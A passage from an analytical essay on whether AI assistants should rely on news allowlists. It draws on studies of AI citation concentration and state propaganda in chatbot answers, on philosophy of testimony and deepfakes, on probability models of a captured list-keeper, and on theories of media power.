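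Google has been able to get news without paying for it in this way. Until 2026, a site could keep its content out of AI Overviews only by giving up traffic from ordinary search. Britain's competition authority ordered Google to let sites opt out, and on 31 August Google gave every site worldwide a setting that removes it from AI Overviews without affecting its search ranking. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, looked for sites that had opted out. Only owners can see the setting, so Liu checked which sites still ranked in search but no longer appeared as sources in the overviews. After a week, AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of the 14,871 sites in the sample that block AI crawlers, and by mid-November there was no sign that many sites had opted out.

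Liu explains that publishers stay with Google because a citation brings some visitors, and a site that leaves gives its place to a competitor. ChatGPT sends fewer visitors. In a study Liu cites, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions sent the user to a website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. So each publisher acts sensibly by blocking assistants that send few readers and staying with Google, but together they give the dominant search company free access to material that its rivals have to buy or do without.

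The New York Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist are among more than 40 new members of SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, as Stanciuc reported in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (2026). IPPR wants collective licences that cover a wide range of outlets. These would help small publishers that no AI company would bother to negotiate with, but somebody would still have to decide which publishers qualify.

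### How concentrated the citations are

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed about 24,000 conversations in which people compared AI search tools. About 9% of the 366,000 citations went to news outlets. The 20 outlets that OpenAI's models cited most received 67.3% of those models' news citations, and Reuters alone received 22.8%. The top 20 had much smaller shares with Google's models (31.9%) and Perplexity's (28.5%). Most of the outlets were reputable, and those with a right-leaning audience received at most 1.2% of any company's news citations.

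News audiences also favour a few big outlets, so these figures don't show whether AI makes the concentration worse. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared AI citations with web traffic to the same outlets, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure from competition policy. The index is calculated by squaring each outlet's percentage share and adding the results. If four outlets each have 25% of the traffic, the index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If an assistant gives one of them 70% of its citations and the others 10% each, the index is 70² + 3 × 10², or 5,200, which is 2.08 times as high.

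Carragher found that ratio for Gemini in the median country. The ratios for the other four systems in the main comparison ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 1.60 for Microsoft's Copilot. Grouping outlets by owner lowered the ratios to between 1.11 and 1.79. If all search traffic in the United States went through AI Overviews and readers followed the citations, the concentration of news ownership there would rise by a third, about 3.4 times the effect of the merger between Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026. However, nobody has shown that readers will follow the citations, and the questions in the main dataset were in English and weighted towards the United States.

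The systems also cite similar outlets. Carragher calculates that the correlation between two systems' rankings of outlets would be about 0.26 if they shared only a tendency to cite popular outlets, but it was 0.65. In 55 of 76 countries, the outlet that AI cited most was not the most visited. Something in how the systems find or select news seems to favour the same outlets, although the study doesn't identify it.

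Yang, by contrast, found that different companies' models cited quite different outlets. The two results are compatible because Yang's measure gives most weight to the few top-ranked outlets, while Carragher's compares whole rankings within each country. Carragher also found that a reader who consults several systems sees noticeably more variety than one who uses only one. Consulting several therefore helps, but less than it would if the companies chose their sources independently.

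### Free propaganda and paywalled journalism

In late 2025, FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan. It found that 57% of the responses cited what it calls state-aligned propaganda. FDD thinks this happened because Western newspapers often have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state outlets are free and publish a great deal. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, the pro-Kremlin network that seems to write for machines. The network did not appear in the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search.

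The explanation is plausible, but the 57% is probably too high for everyday use, because about two-thirds of the prompts were written with a slant. FDD's own experts also decided which outlets counted as state-aligned, and they included Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government mostly funds and which appeared in 52% of responses. The ratings that Yang used class Al Jazeera as a high-quality source, so an allowlist built on them would have admitted an outlet that one built on FDD's judgment would have excluded.

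The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found a lower figure in a narrower test. It put 300 queries about the war in Ukraine to chatbots in five languages, and 18% of responses contained Russian state-attributed content. The rate was just over 10% for neutral questions and almost a quarter for questions designed to draw out pro-Russian views.

The most recent evidence is more reassuring. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with 30 questions built on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The chatbots also cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. This suggests that the problem came mostly from search, at least in English.

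Carragher found that AI systems showed no general preference for state media when answering questions in English. But when people asked in their own country's language, the systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference.

FDD mainly proposes that AI companies keep indexes of state-aligned media, label those outlets and rank them lower. It admits that any index of reputable media would be "inherently fraught", but thinks state alignment is easier to establish. The dispute over Al Jazeera suggests it isn't much easier. Opening up good journalism to AI systems, through payment or public funding, would address the cause FDD identifies without anyone having to decide which outlets are propaganda.

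### Concentration without a list

AI citations have therefore become concentrated, although hardly any of these companies has adopted an allowlist for news. The companies favour some sources through the search engine they use, the deals they sign and the tendencies of their models, and publishers add to the concentration by blocking some AI companies and not others. The motives are mostly commercial or legal rather than fear of manipulation, though Apple says its partnerships will make Siri's answers more accurate and up to date, which is at least close to the motive in the second premise.

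This concentration is milder than what an allowlist would produce. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models cited 707 different news sites, Google's cited 881 and Perplexity's 1,430. The economist's new page would probably lose out to Reuters, but it could still surface on a question Reuters hadn't covered. A strict allowlist would prevent that.

The second premise holds so far only in a weak form, because companies prefer some sources but seldom exclude the rest. Some of the concentration described in the third premise has happened anyway, so this weakness undermines the full argument less than it might seem to. Rejecting allowlists would leave people with assistants' existing source preferences, which are harder to see than a list. Users also put little pressure on companies to change those preferences. Yang found no sign that people preferred an answer because of the quality or political leaning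 of the news outlets it cited.

Omissions are easier to notice in a published list. People learned that RÚV, Iceland's national broadcaster, was missing from the Icelandic answers only because researchers counted the citations. If the service had published an approved list without RÚV, someone would probably have complained the same day.

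## What a listener gains and loses by trusting a list

A reader who follows an allowlist relies on the list-keeper's word about which sources to trust. Both the list and what its sources say are what philosophers call "testimony", which covers any case of learning something because someone says it, whether the speaker is a witness in court, a newspaper or a passer-by giving directions. The list can save the reader a lot of checking, but the reader needs some reason to trust the list-keeper, and philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what sort of reason that has to be.

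### How far to trust a stranger

David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, argued that we should trust witnesses only as far as experience has shown that their reports match the facts. We have learned that people mostly remember well, lean towards the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Without that experience, Hume thought, we would have no reason to believe anybody. He held that witnesses deserve less trust when they contradict each other, are few in number, have an interest in the matter, or speak too hesitantly or too forcefully, and that a surprising claim needs better witnesses than an ordinary one.

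Philosophers now call this view reductionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) explains that reductionists deny that testimony is an independent source of authority. They think the listener's own perception, memory and reasoning ultimately justify believing a speaker.

Thomas Reid, in *Inquiry into the Human Mind*, replied that people trust others before they have reasons to. If people believed only what they had grounds to believe, small children would be the most suspicious, and nobody could teach them anything. Yet children believe everything they are told until someone deceives them. Even most adults could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what others tell them. Reid concluded that we have a natural disposition to believe what people say, which experience gradually restrains. He thought this disposition works because speakers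 have a matching one to tell the truth, and even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for each lie.

*Testimony* (1992), by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, gives the best-known modern version of this anti-reductionist view. Coady objected that Hume's appeal to experience is either too weak or circular. No single person has checked enough reports against the facts to show that people are generally reliable, and appealing to everyone's experience is circular because a listener knows about most of it only from what others say. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, much like perception or memory.

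Hume's starting point resembles an allowlist, because a speaker earns belief by showing some evidence of reliability, while Reid's resembles a blocklist, because the listener believes a speaker until there is a reason for doubt. But both philosophers were writing about what to believe, and an allowlist controls what a person can hear. Hume thought that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost had "reasoned justly", since nothing in the prince's experience resembled it. The prince was still wrong, and reports from more travellers could have changed his mind. A strict allowlist would have kept him from hearing those reports, which neither theory of testimony recommends.

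### When the stranger may be a machine

Hume's evidence for trusting strangers came from dealing with human beings, and it does not carry over to text or video that an AI may have made. A swarm of AI personas can supply as many witnesses as its operator wants, each seemingly of good character and with no apparent stake in the matter. A witness's manner doesn't help much either. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings) from real videos. And an operator with thousands of personas has little to fear if one is exposed. A follower of Hume would have to start a new record of how often unfamiliar online sources are right, and might find that they deserve trust on recipes but not on elections.

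Reid's argument also gives little reason to trust machine-made speech, because it depends on the speaker's natural tendency to say what they think, and a reader often can't tell whether a person is speaking. Anti-reductionists have always accepted that good grounds for suspicion override default trust, and a flood of fakes on a subject is one such ground. So both views advise caution where fakes are common. On subjects that forgers ignore, Reid would still trust by default, while Hume would want some evidence about every kind of source, including list-keepers.

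The philosopher Regina Rini thinks fakes could also damage trust between people. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), she argues that recordings have kept people honest for more than a century. Recordings sometimes correct a lie, as when a tape showed that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere in the Watergate inquiry. More often they deter lies, because anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. Rini worries more that people will stop believing real recordings than that they will believe fakes.

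One of Rini's examples shows what they would lose. In 2016, a reporter said that Donald Trump's campaign manager had grabbed her arm. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 reporters and cameras present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, taken from different angles, showing him do it. If anyone could have faked both videos overnight, the campaign could have dismissed them. Rini suggested that within a few years people might have little reason to trust strangers' testimony, but called this prediction speculative.

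Don Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. Roughly, a video is informative if it is much more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. Suppose a video of a minister taking a bribe would turn up in 10% of cases where the bribe happened and in one case in 10,000 where it didn't. The video is then 1,000 times as likely if the minister was guilty. If forgers would also make such a video 2% of the time, whether or not there was a bribe, the ratio falls to about six. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis compared the value of such evidence to that of a drawing.

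Several philosophers think these fears are exaggerated. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that deepfake technology is not especially good at producing believable political falsehoods. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, dispute Fallis's claim that deepfakes greatly reduce the information in images.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, makes the objection to Rini that matters most for lists. People could alter photographs long before AI, and they still trust press photographs because newsrooms punish anyone who manipulates them. Viewers rely on the practice of making, editing and publishing images, which stays trustworthy as long as its members enforce the rules. Sources can also check one another, so trust in testimony may not depend on recordings as heavily as Rini thinks.

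This is a good reason not to expect a general collapse of trust. But it reassures the viewer only about images from people who work under such rules, not about a video from an unknown account. Habgood-Coote's argument therefore gives some support to sorting sources and suggests how to do it. A list-keeper could ask whether a source would suffer for publishing a fake, which is easier to establish than whether everything it publishes is true.

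### How a novice could check the list-keeper

People have limited time, so they need sources they can trust without much verifying, as Fallis points out in *Seeing is not believing*. That need existed before AI, and it makes lists attractive. The philosopher John Hardwig went further in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), arguing that relying on others is often more rational than thinking for oneself. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work. Each had to rely on colleagues' results, and readers outside the field had to rely on all of them. Someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think somebody else does.

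Hardwig's point supports relying on a good list-keeper, but it also shows why a bad one is hard to detect. A reader who could judge the reliability of a thousand sources would hardly need the list. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between rival experts, and all five could also apply to list-keepers.

The novice can listen to the experts argue. A list-keeper who publishes criteria and answers critics in detail gives readers something to judge, even if they can't follow every point. But fluent argument is a weaker sign of expertise now that AI systems can out-argue champion debaters.

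A novice can also see whether other experts agree. Goldman warned that the number who agree means little if the others would repeat whatever the leader said. The Icelandic service Evrópuvefur copied its list of trusted domains from a fact-checking site, so the agreement between those two lists was no evidence that either was right. Agreement between lists that different people had compiled independently would be better evidence.

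A reader can also consult people who assess experts, such as auditors or accreditation bodies, but then faces the same problem of deciding whether to trust them. Evidence of interests and biases is often easier to use. A voter may not be able to judge a fisheries model but can understand that the ministry whose policy depends on the model also pays the list-keeper.

Goldman was most hopeful about track records. A novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculations, but can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. News sources also make claims that anyone can eventually check, such as when a school will close or how many votes a candidate won. If the approved sources do well on these, readers have some evidence about the list that doesn't depend on another expert.

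A track record is least useful when someone has deliberately captured the list. Even random errors take work to find. If one claim in 20 were false, a reader who checked 59 at random would still have about a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong. Under a captured list-keeper, the errors need not be random. The approved sources could mislead readers about a single vote while reporting the weather and football accurately for years.

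Readers who keep to the list also see only some of its mistakes. They may notice when an approved source publishes something false, but not when an excluded source was right. Publishing the list doesn't help them notice that a website they have never heard of is missing. Somebody therefore has to read outside the list to test it fairly, which nobody can do if the list binds everyone.

For Hume, the chain of people vouching for others ends in things the listener has observed. Reid would let it end in trust that the listener has so far had no reason to withdraw. In practice, people use both. A reader might trust a list-keeper at first, check a few claims about familiar matters, and pay attention when outsiders report mistakes. These checks are usually enough to expose a careless list-keeper, but they protect the reader much less against one that someone has captured for a particular purpose.

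### What agreement between five sources is worth

Some philosophers set a standard for knowledge that almost no source could meet. In a well-known thought experiment, a driver sees a real barn in an area full of convincing barn fronts and believes it is a barn. The belief is true only by luck, so many philosophers deny that it counts as knowledge. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that good deepfakes could put viewers of genuine videos in the same position, even if fakes were rare. A small chance that a list-keeper has been captured might do the same to a list's readers. It is more useful to compare a list with the open web by how much each should raise a listener's confidence.

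Suppose five sources all assert that Iceland would keep control of its fishing quotas. Each source asserts such a claim with probability 0.75 if it is true and 0.25 if it is false. One assertion is three times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by three. If the sources are independent, meaning that their errors don't come from a common cause, five assertions multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. A listener who started at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1, would end up 99.6% sure.

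Now suppose all five are on one allowlist, and there is a 5% chance that someone controls the list-keeper and can make all five assert the claim, whether or not it is true.

- If the claim is true, the chance that all five assert it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.75⁵, or about 0.275.
- If the claim is false, the chance is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25⁵, or about 0.051.

The first figure divided by the second is about 5.4, so a small chance of capture removes most of the value of the agreement. Five honest sources would almost never agree on a false claim by accident, so when all five assert something false, the cause is nearly always capture.

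Two sources that were certainly independent would multiply the odds by nine, which is better evidence than the five on the list provide. But a reader on the open web can't be certain that sources are independent either. If there is a 30% chance that one operator runs all five websites, the same calculation shows that the odds are multiplied by only about 1.6 (0.466 divided by 0.301), so the list is clearly better.

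| Who asserts the claim | Odds multiplied by | A listener at 50% moves to |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five independent sources | 243 | 99.6% |
| Two independent sources | 9 | 90% |
| Five listed sources, 5% chance of capture | 5.4 | 84% |
| Five open-web sources, 30% chance of a single operator | 1.6 | 61% |

The 5% and the 30% are invented, and the result depends on them. The example also assumes that the sources are equally reliable in both settings when nobody controls them, and that control is either complete or absent. Under these assumptions, the comparison depends only on whether a captured list-keeper is less likely than a single operator behind the websites. However accurate the sources are, their agreement can multiply the odds by at most 20 with a 5% chance of capture, and by at most about 3.3 with a 30% chance of a single operator.

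The chances also vary by subject. Few people would bother to capture a list-keeper over a recipe, but many might before a referendum, especially if most voters used the same list. On the open web, a single operator is a greater danger on subjects that few other sites cover. We therefore can't use one figure for the whole web to conclude that a list is always better or always worse.

Complete agreement can even be weaker evidence than agreement with one dissenter. If four of the five listed sources assert the claim and the other does not, the odds rise by a factor of 27, five times as much as when all five agree. The dissenter is evidence against the claim, but also proves that nobody is making all five say the same thing. A clever manipulator would leave a dissenter or two in place, so dissent rules out only crude control. Longer lists of agreeing sources don't solve the problem. With a 5%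 chance of capture, ten sources in full agreement would multiply the odds by only about two, because ten honest sources would rarely all assert even a true claim, and their agreement would therefore suggest capture.

Sources can share errors without any manipulation. If five newspapers reprint one agency report, together they provide only one source's worth of evidence. This can happen on a list or on the open web, but it is more likely if the list-keeper approves only outlets that use the same agency.

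A reader can improve on both options by combining them. Suppose a second list has a different keeper and five different sources, with the same 5% risk of capture. If the two lists are independent and all ten sources agree, the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of about 29, more than any single list with that risk could achieve. A source outside the list can also help. Even with a 30% chance that it was a fake made to push the claim, its assertion would multiply the odds by about 1.7, as long as its operator had no connection to the list-keeper. A reader whose assistant excludes everything off the list loses that evidence.

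### Truthful speakers left off the list

That loss falls on speakers too. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) gives the best-known account of how people can wrong someone by failing to believe them. A speaker suffers a credibility deficit when listeners give the speaker's word less weight than it deserves. If prejudice causes the deficit, Fricker calls it testimonial injustice. A main example is Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whom a white jury convicts of rape despite strong evidence of his innocence. Fricker argues that the jury wrongs Robinson as a person who knows something, in addition to the practical harm it does him. Fricker also describes cases where prejudice keeps people from asking for someone's view at all.

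A truthful speaker whom an allowlist excludes gets no credibility, because nobody hears the speaker. But list-keepers usually exclude a source because they have never assessed it, and Fricker does not count innocent mistakes as testimonial injustice. The retired economist with a new website and the voters both lose something, but a rule that applies equally to every unknown site need not express prejudice. Prejudice can enter when the list-keeper sets the criteria or decides which applications to take seriously. Fricker gives the example of journal referees with a dogmatic bias against a research method, and a list-keeper could be similarly biased against people without university posts.

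Honest strangers also lose credibility on the open web. In the worked example, an honest stranger's word would multiply the odds by three if everyone knew the speaker was genuine, but by only 1.7 if there were a 30% chance that the speaker was fake. Forgers are responsible for that loss. A strict list reduces the factor to one, so the stranger's word makes no difference. The list-keeper is responsible for this further loss, which may be acceptable on a subject full of fakes but is hard to justify elsewhere.

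Suppose an employee of a fisheries ministry anonymously posts documents showing that officials hid an unwelcome estimate. Hume thought that full confidence in testimony required many witnesses of good sense and integrity, with reputations to lose, describing events so public that a lie would be found out. The whistleblower is a single witness to secret events, whose reputation readers can't check because being named could mean losing a job. A forger's page would look very similar. A list-keeper who leaves the whistleblower's page off the list is therefore not showing prejudice, even though the documents are real.

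The whistleblower's best option is to take the documents to an approved newspaper, which can examine them and risk its own reputation on the story. This works if at least one approved outlet is willing to publish and doesn't depend on the ministry. If the ministry has captured the list-keeper, it may be able to close off every such outlet at once. The public may then misread the silence, because people often reason that if something were true, they would have heard about it by now. Habgood-Coote discusses this habit in connection with the philosopher Sandy Goldberg. If five independent sources were silent, the odds of the claim would fall by a factor of 243. If there were a 5% chance that someone had silenced all five, the odds should fall by a factor of only 5.4. Readers who don't allow for capture will be far too confident that nothing has happened.

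A local newspaper that opened last month has no record either, but its case for admission is much better. It can name its editor, give an address and publish corrections. Its readers can check many of its stories, since they know whether the bridge is closed and can ask a neighbour what happened at the council meeting. By Goldman's standards, it is among the easiest sources to test. But if the list-keeper requires two years of reliable reporting, the paper may never qualify, because an assistant that follows the list won't show it to anyone, and it may run out of readers and money first.

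A waiting period like this is not prejudiced in itself. It comes closer to Fricker's injustice if it mostly keeps out newspapers that serve poor towns or recent immigrants and the list-keeper refuses to reconsider after someone points this out, because Fricker treats resistance to evidence as a mark of prejudice. The list-keeper could avoid much of the harm by provisionally admitting new newspapers as soon as they have a named editor and a way to correct mistakes. Somebody would have to check that the editors exist, since a fraudster could invent one.

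Provisional entry would not help the whistleblower, or a passer-by who publishes only one video. Rini notes that recordings have sometimes let members of marginalised groups confront a public that did not believe them, as smartphone videos of police brutality against Black people did in the United States. Deepfakes make such videos easier to dismiss. A strict allowlist adds a second obstacle, because people will see the video only if an approved outlet decides to show it.

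## What epistemic power is, and when its concentration is dangerous

The third premise is that a few groups will end up maintaining the allowlists most people use, which will give them power over belief. How much power they gain depends largely on what else the users read and watch.

### How one company can shape someone's beliefs

In *Media Power Through Epistemic Funnels*, the legal scholar Erin Miller (2022) describes a person as being in an "epistemic funnel" when they get most of their information on a topic from one company. This can give the company epistemic power even if it writes none of the information, because it can shape what the person learns by choosing what to show.

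People often come to depend on one party for their information without meaning to. Someone who opens a social network to see friends' pet photos, and looks for politics nowhere else, gets their political information from that network. Someone else may read two newspapers and watch a news channel without knowing that one owner coordinates all three. An assistant with a default allowlist could have a similar effect, because its answers might cite five newspapers that were all approved by the same list-keeper.

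In Miller's account, one party has power over another if it can get the other to do something they otherwise wouldn't, by subverting their agency (their ability to set goals, make plans and carry them out). A columnist who persuades thousands of readers to vote Green has no power over them in this sense, because the readers weighed the arguments, but a hypnotist who got them to vote Green would have such power. Miller thinks severely skewing the information people receive is more like hypnosis, because on a contested question people need to hear both sides, in very roughly equal proportions, to form a justified belief.

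In Miller's example, Bolivar hates politics and asks an aunt about the candidates every Election Day. The aunt could present the best arguments for one side and the weakest for the other, and Bolivar would have no way to tell.

The fact that people choose their own filters only partly answers the concern about concentrated power. A politician who asks an intern for arguments in favour of a bill gets a one-sided file by choice. But if the bill has several versions and the intern secretly includes only arguments for one, the intern has gained power over the politician. Likewise, a patient who chooses to do without blogs by picking a list of medical sites hasn't also agreed to lose a journal that the list-keeper dropped for criticising a sponsor.

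Miller accepts that the requirement to hear both sides is demanding, and that under it most people would find many of their beliefs unjustified. The requirement has to apply only to sincere speakers, because otherwise a forger could claim half of everyone's attention by inventing a second side.

### Power depends on who else has it

*Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* (2026), an essay in the Texas Law Review, treats a platform's power over belief as relative to that of the institutions around it. Facebook had strong power in Myanmar, where people had few other sources and the state had limited capacity. Platforms in China have little, because the state decides what they carry. In the United States, platforms borrowed authority from health agencies during the pandemic, and Meta moved from professional fact-checkers to notes written by users after the 2024 election. Elon Musk misjudged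 X's power relative to the state's in Brazil, where X ignored the supreme court's orders to remove certain accounts. The country blocked X, and Musk eventually gave in and paid the fine.

Two lists with the same number of users could give their keepers very different amounts of power, so counting users is not enough to measure it. For example, if a company changes its approved sources whenever the government changes, the government holds much of the power over the company's users.

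Epistemic power can take three forms. A censor has power over what people say, a search engine over what they see, and a doctor or fact-checker over who is believed. The third form requires no control over what anyone else publishes.

A list-keeper mainly has power over what people see, and some power over who is believed, because approval works as a recommendation. A list-keeper can't make an approved newspaper print anything, but can usually find and approve a source that already publishes what the keeper wants people to read. Newspapers that depend on the list for readers may also avoid stories that could get them removed.

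Exposure can lead people to believe a source even when nobody intends it. The Texas Law Review essay describes how a change to Twitter's algorithm accidentally put the menswear writer Derek Guy in front of all its users. Guy became an influential commentator, and the essay's author admits to absorbing his rules about men's jackets.

### Measuring power by attention

Andrea Prat's *Media Power* (2015) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would if reporting were unbiased. The usual measures, such as television ratings, miss much of this power because they ignore what else each viewer watches or reads.

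In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat gives the example of a country of 20 million people where two television channels have 10 million viewers each. The first channel's viewers use no other news source. Half of the second channel's viewers use one other source, and the rest use three others. If people divide their attention equally among their sources, the first channel has 50% of the country's attention and the second has 18.75%, although their ratings are identical.

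In the simplest version of Prat's model, each voter remembers one news item from a randomly chosen source. An owner with an attention share of *a*, who reports only items that favour one candidate, can overturn a lead of up to *a*/(1 − *a*). Suppose the better candidate would win by 60% to 40% if all reporting were honest. The biased owner wins over a fraction *a* of all voters, and the better candidate gets 60% of the rest. The better candidate therefore loses once *a* exceeds one sixth, the share at which *a*/(1 − *a*) equals 0.2, or the 20-point lead.

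This is a worst case, in which voters never suspect bias and never switch to another source. Under these assumptions, Prat found that News Corp, the owner of Fox News, could have overturned a 22-point lead in the United States. In a more realistic calculation, based on estimates of how much Fox News had changed votes and with 91% of voters treated as immune, News Corp had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election. Large attention shares are common. Columbia Business School reports that Prat and a co-author found at least one organisation with a share of 8% or more in each of the 36 countries they studied.

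The same calculation gives a rough upper limit on a list-keeper's attention share, if we treat the list-keeper as the owner of every source on the allowlist. Suppose that 80% of voters use an assistant with the same list before a referendum. Half of these users rely entirely on the assistant, and the other half divide their attention equally between the assistant and television. The list-keeper's attention share is then 60%. If every user instead divided their attention equally among the assistant and three other sources, the share would be 20%.

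If one voter in ten follows one of their sources at random, the list-keeper could direct 6% of the votes in the first case and 2% in the second. In Iceland's referendum, a tie would have required 2.8% of voters to switch sides. About 53% of the directed voters would otherwise have voted with the winning side, so the first list-keeper could have switched about 3.2% of the votes and changed the result. The second could have switched only about 1.1%, even though the same number of people would have used the list.

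### Four tests of danger

**How much of people's information does it affect?** This is the best question to start with, but an average can hide the people most at risk. According to Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, people tend to rely on fewer news sources if they are older, female, poorly paid or without a college education. A list that affects only a modest share of the public's information could control nearly everything that some of these people learn about an election.

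A large share is also less worrying on settled questions. Miller notes that nobody needs several historians to find out who was king of France in 1789, and that a patient with a routine complaint can reasonably rely on one doctor. Whether the French Revolution was justified is contested, and the share of information on contested subjects like this is the one that matters.

**How easily can people switch?** This test is weaker than it looks. Miller compares someone who could leave a funnel, but doesn't realise they are in one, to a prisoner who hasn't noticed the key within reach. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with American computer users, found that many Google users never switched back after the researchers changed their default search engine to Bing, apparently because they weren't paying attention. Making people choose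 a search engine hardly helped Bing. An earlier version of the paper put the gain at 1.1 percentage points. But many of the Google users whom the researchers paid to try Bing preferred to keep it. A setting that lets people change their list therefore offers little protection unless they have some experience of the alternatives.

Whether people can notice abuse matters mostly because noticing it gives them a reason to switch or complain. Harris argues on the Blog of the APA that heavy-handed control of information tends to be obvious, which makes people suspicious and sends them looking for alternatives. Subtle control is harder to spot. Miller cites an experiment with biased search results in which only a small group of participants noticed the bias. Personalised results make bias even harder to notice, because each user sees different results and can't easily compare them with other people's.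 A published allowlist that applies to everyone avoids that problem.

But visibility also carries a risk. Harris warns that concern about who controls the evidence can turn into paranoia, as when people take researchers' control of climate data as a sign of fraud. It helps more if a list-keeper publishes its reasons along with its decisions.

**Can people undo the damage?** This test deserves the most weight. Restoring a source to a list takes minutes, but a local newspaper that went bankrupt while off the list may never return. An election is even harder to undo, because the winner stays in office for years even though the persuasive effect of a conversation with an AI fades within months.

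Reversal is hardest when a list-keeper can hide the facts that would lead people to demand it. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* argues that clear public understanding protects against seizures of power. If people understand their own interests, a leader trying to dismantle democracy will struggle to win a referendum or a majority in parliament. Courts and legislatures are also more likely to resist, because they respond to public opinion. An allowlist could strengthen this protection if it is good or remove it if it is captured.

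The note describes itself as a half-hour sketch of the favourable case, and acknowledges that a powerful executive could ignore public opinion or collude with private interests. It also suggests that not everyone needs to be well informed, since better tools for journalists, lawyers and academics could protect everyone else. If that is right, an allowlist is much less dangerous when these professionals can and do read outside it.

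### Applying the tests

| Who controls the information | Share of information | Switching | Would people notice abuse? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical regulator | High, on a narrow subject | Very hard | Often, because other countries' regulators assess the same drugs | Decisions, yes; harm to patients, not always |
| Encyclopedia with a public edit history | Moderate, on many subjects | Easy | Probably on popular pages, less so on obscure ones | Quickly |
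| Parent's filter | Very high, in one household | Impossible for a small child | The child rarely would | Mostly, as the child grows up |
| National broadcaster | Often high | Easy | Probably, because everyone gets the same programmes | Depends on who appoints its managers |
| Default AI assistant | Low for news today | Easy, but people seldom do it | Probably not | Settings, yes; the effect on a vote, no |

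The parent's filter does badly on the first three tests but poses the least danger to society, because a parent who abuses it affects one family. The tests describe the power over each person, so we also have to ask how many people are subject to it. If millions of parents bought the same filter, the company that kept its list could affect millions of families by abusing it.

A medical regulator's power is tolerable mainly because evidence can often settle the questions it covers and foreign regulators can expose its mistakes. An encyclopedia such as Wikipedia, where anyone can see an edit and reverse it, passes most of the tests. It would do worse if other sources copied its mistakes before anyone corrected them.

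A national broadcaster can be more dangerous. Television still reaches 52% of people for news, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Prat cites research showing that coverage on Italian state television changed suddenly when Silvio Berlusconi came to power. The change was visible and switching channels was easy, but the research found that only a minority of viewers switched. The BBC had the largest attention share in Britain in 2016, but regulators reviewing a media merger noted that its funding and governance put special pressure on it to be impartial. Miller would count these arrangements as a constraint, but not a record of good behaviour, which new management could abandon at any time.

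The default AI assistant does not yet have a large enough share of people's attention to be very dangerous. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call AI their main source. Press Gazette reports that use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States. Many users also seem to check the original source. In 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to it. That would be nearly half of the users, if they reported their habits accurately.

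Those numbers could change quickly, since 17% of the youngest adults already use chatbots for news. A third of users also ask chatbots how reliable a news source is, which gives an assistant some power over which sources people believe as well as what they see. Of the five, the assistant has the worst combination of low visibility and passive users, so its list would become the most dangerous if its share of attention grew.

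### Why lists gather in few hands, and why they might not

Vetting thousands of sources costs about the same whether a hundred people use the resulting list or a hundred million, so a list-keeper with more users spends less per user. Size may also help a list-keeper stay honest. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models firms that certify quality and finds that honest certification is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can do it more cheaply than several. If list-keeping works the same way, many small competitors might be easier to corrupt than one big list-keeper with a valuable reputation.

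*Intermediaries Revisited* finds that mature certification markets end up with a handful of firms that are hard for customers to judge or leave. The resulting profits give these firms a reason to protect their reputations, but their secure position also lets them periodically spend less on accuracy.

Defaults add to the concentration, since most people will use whatever list comes with their assistant. Fear of blame adds to it too, because a company in trouble over a false answer could defend itself more easily if it had followed a list that everyone else used. The Texas Law Review essay observes that platforms regulate themselves when they fear the state will do it, and use outside experts to make their decisions look legitimate. A shared list also has advantages for its users. The note on epistemic interventions points out that tools for tracking reliability bring many of their benefits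 only when most people trust and use them.

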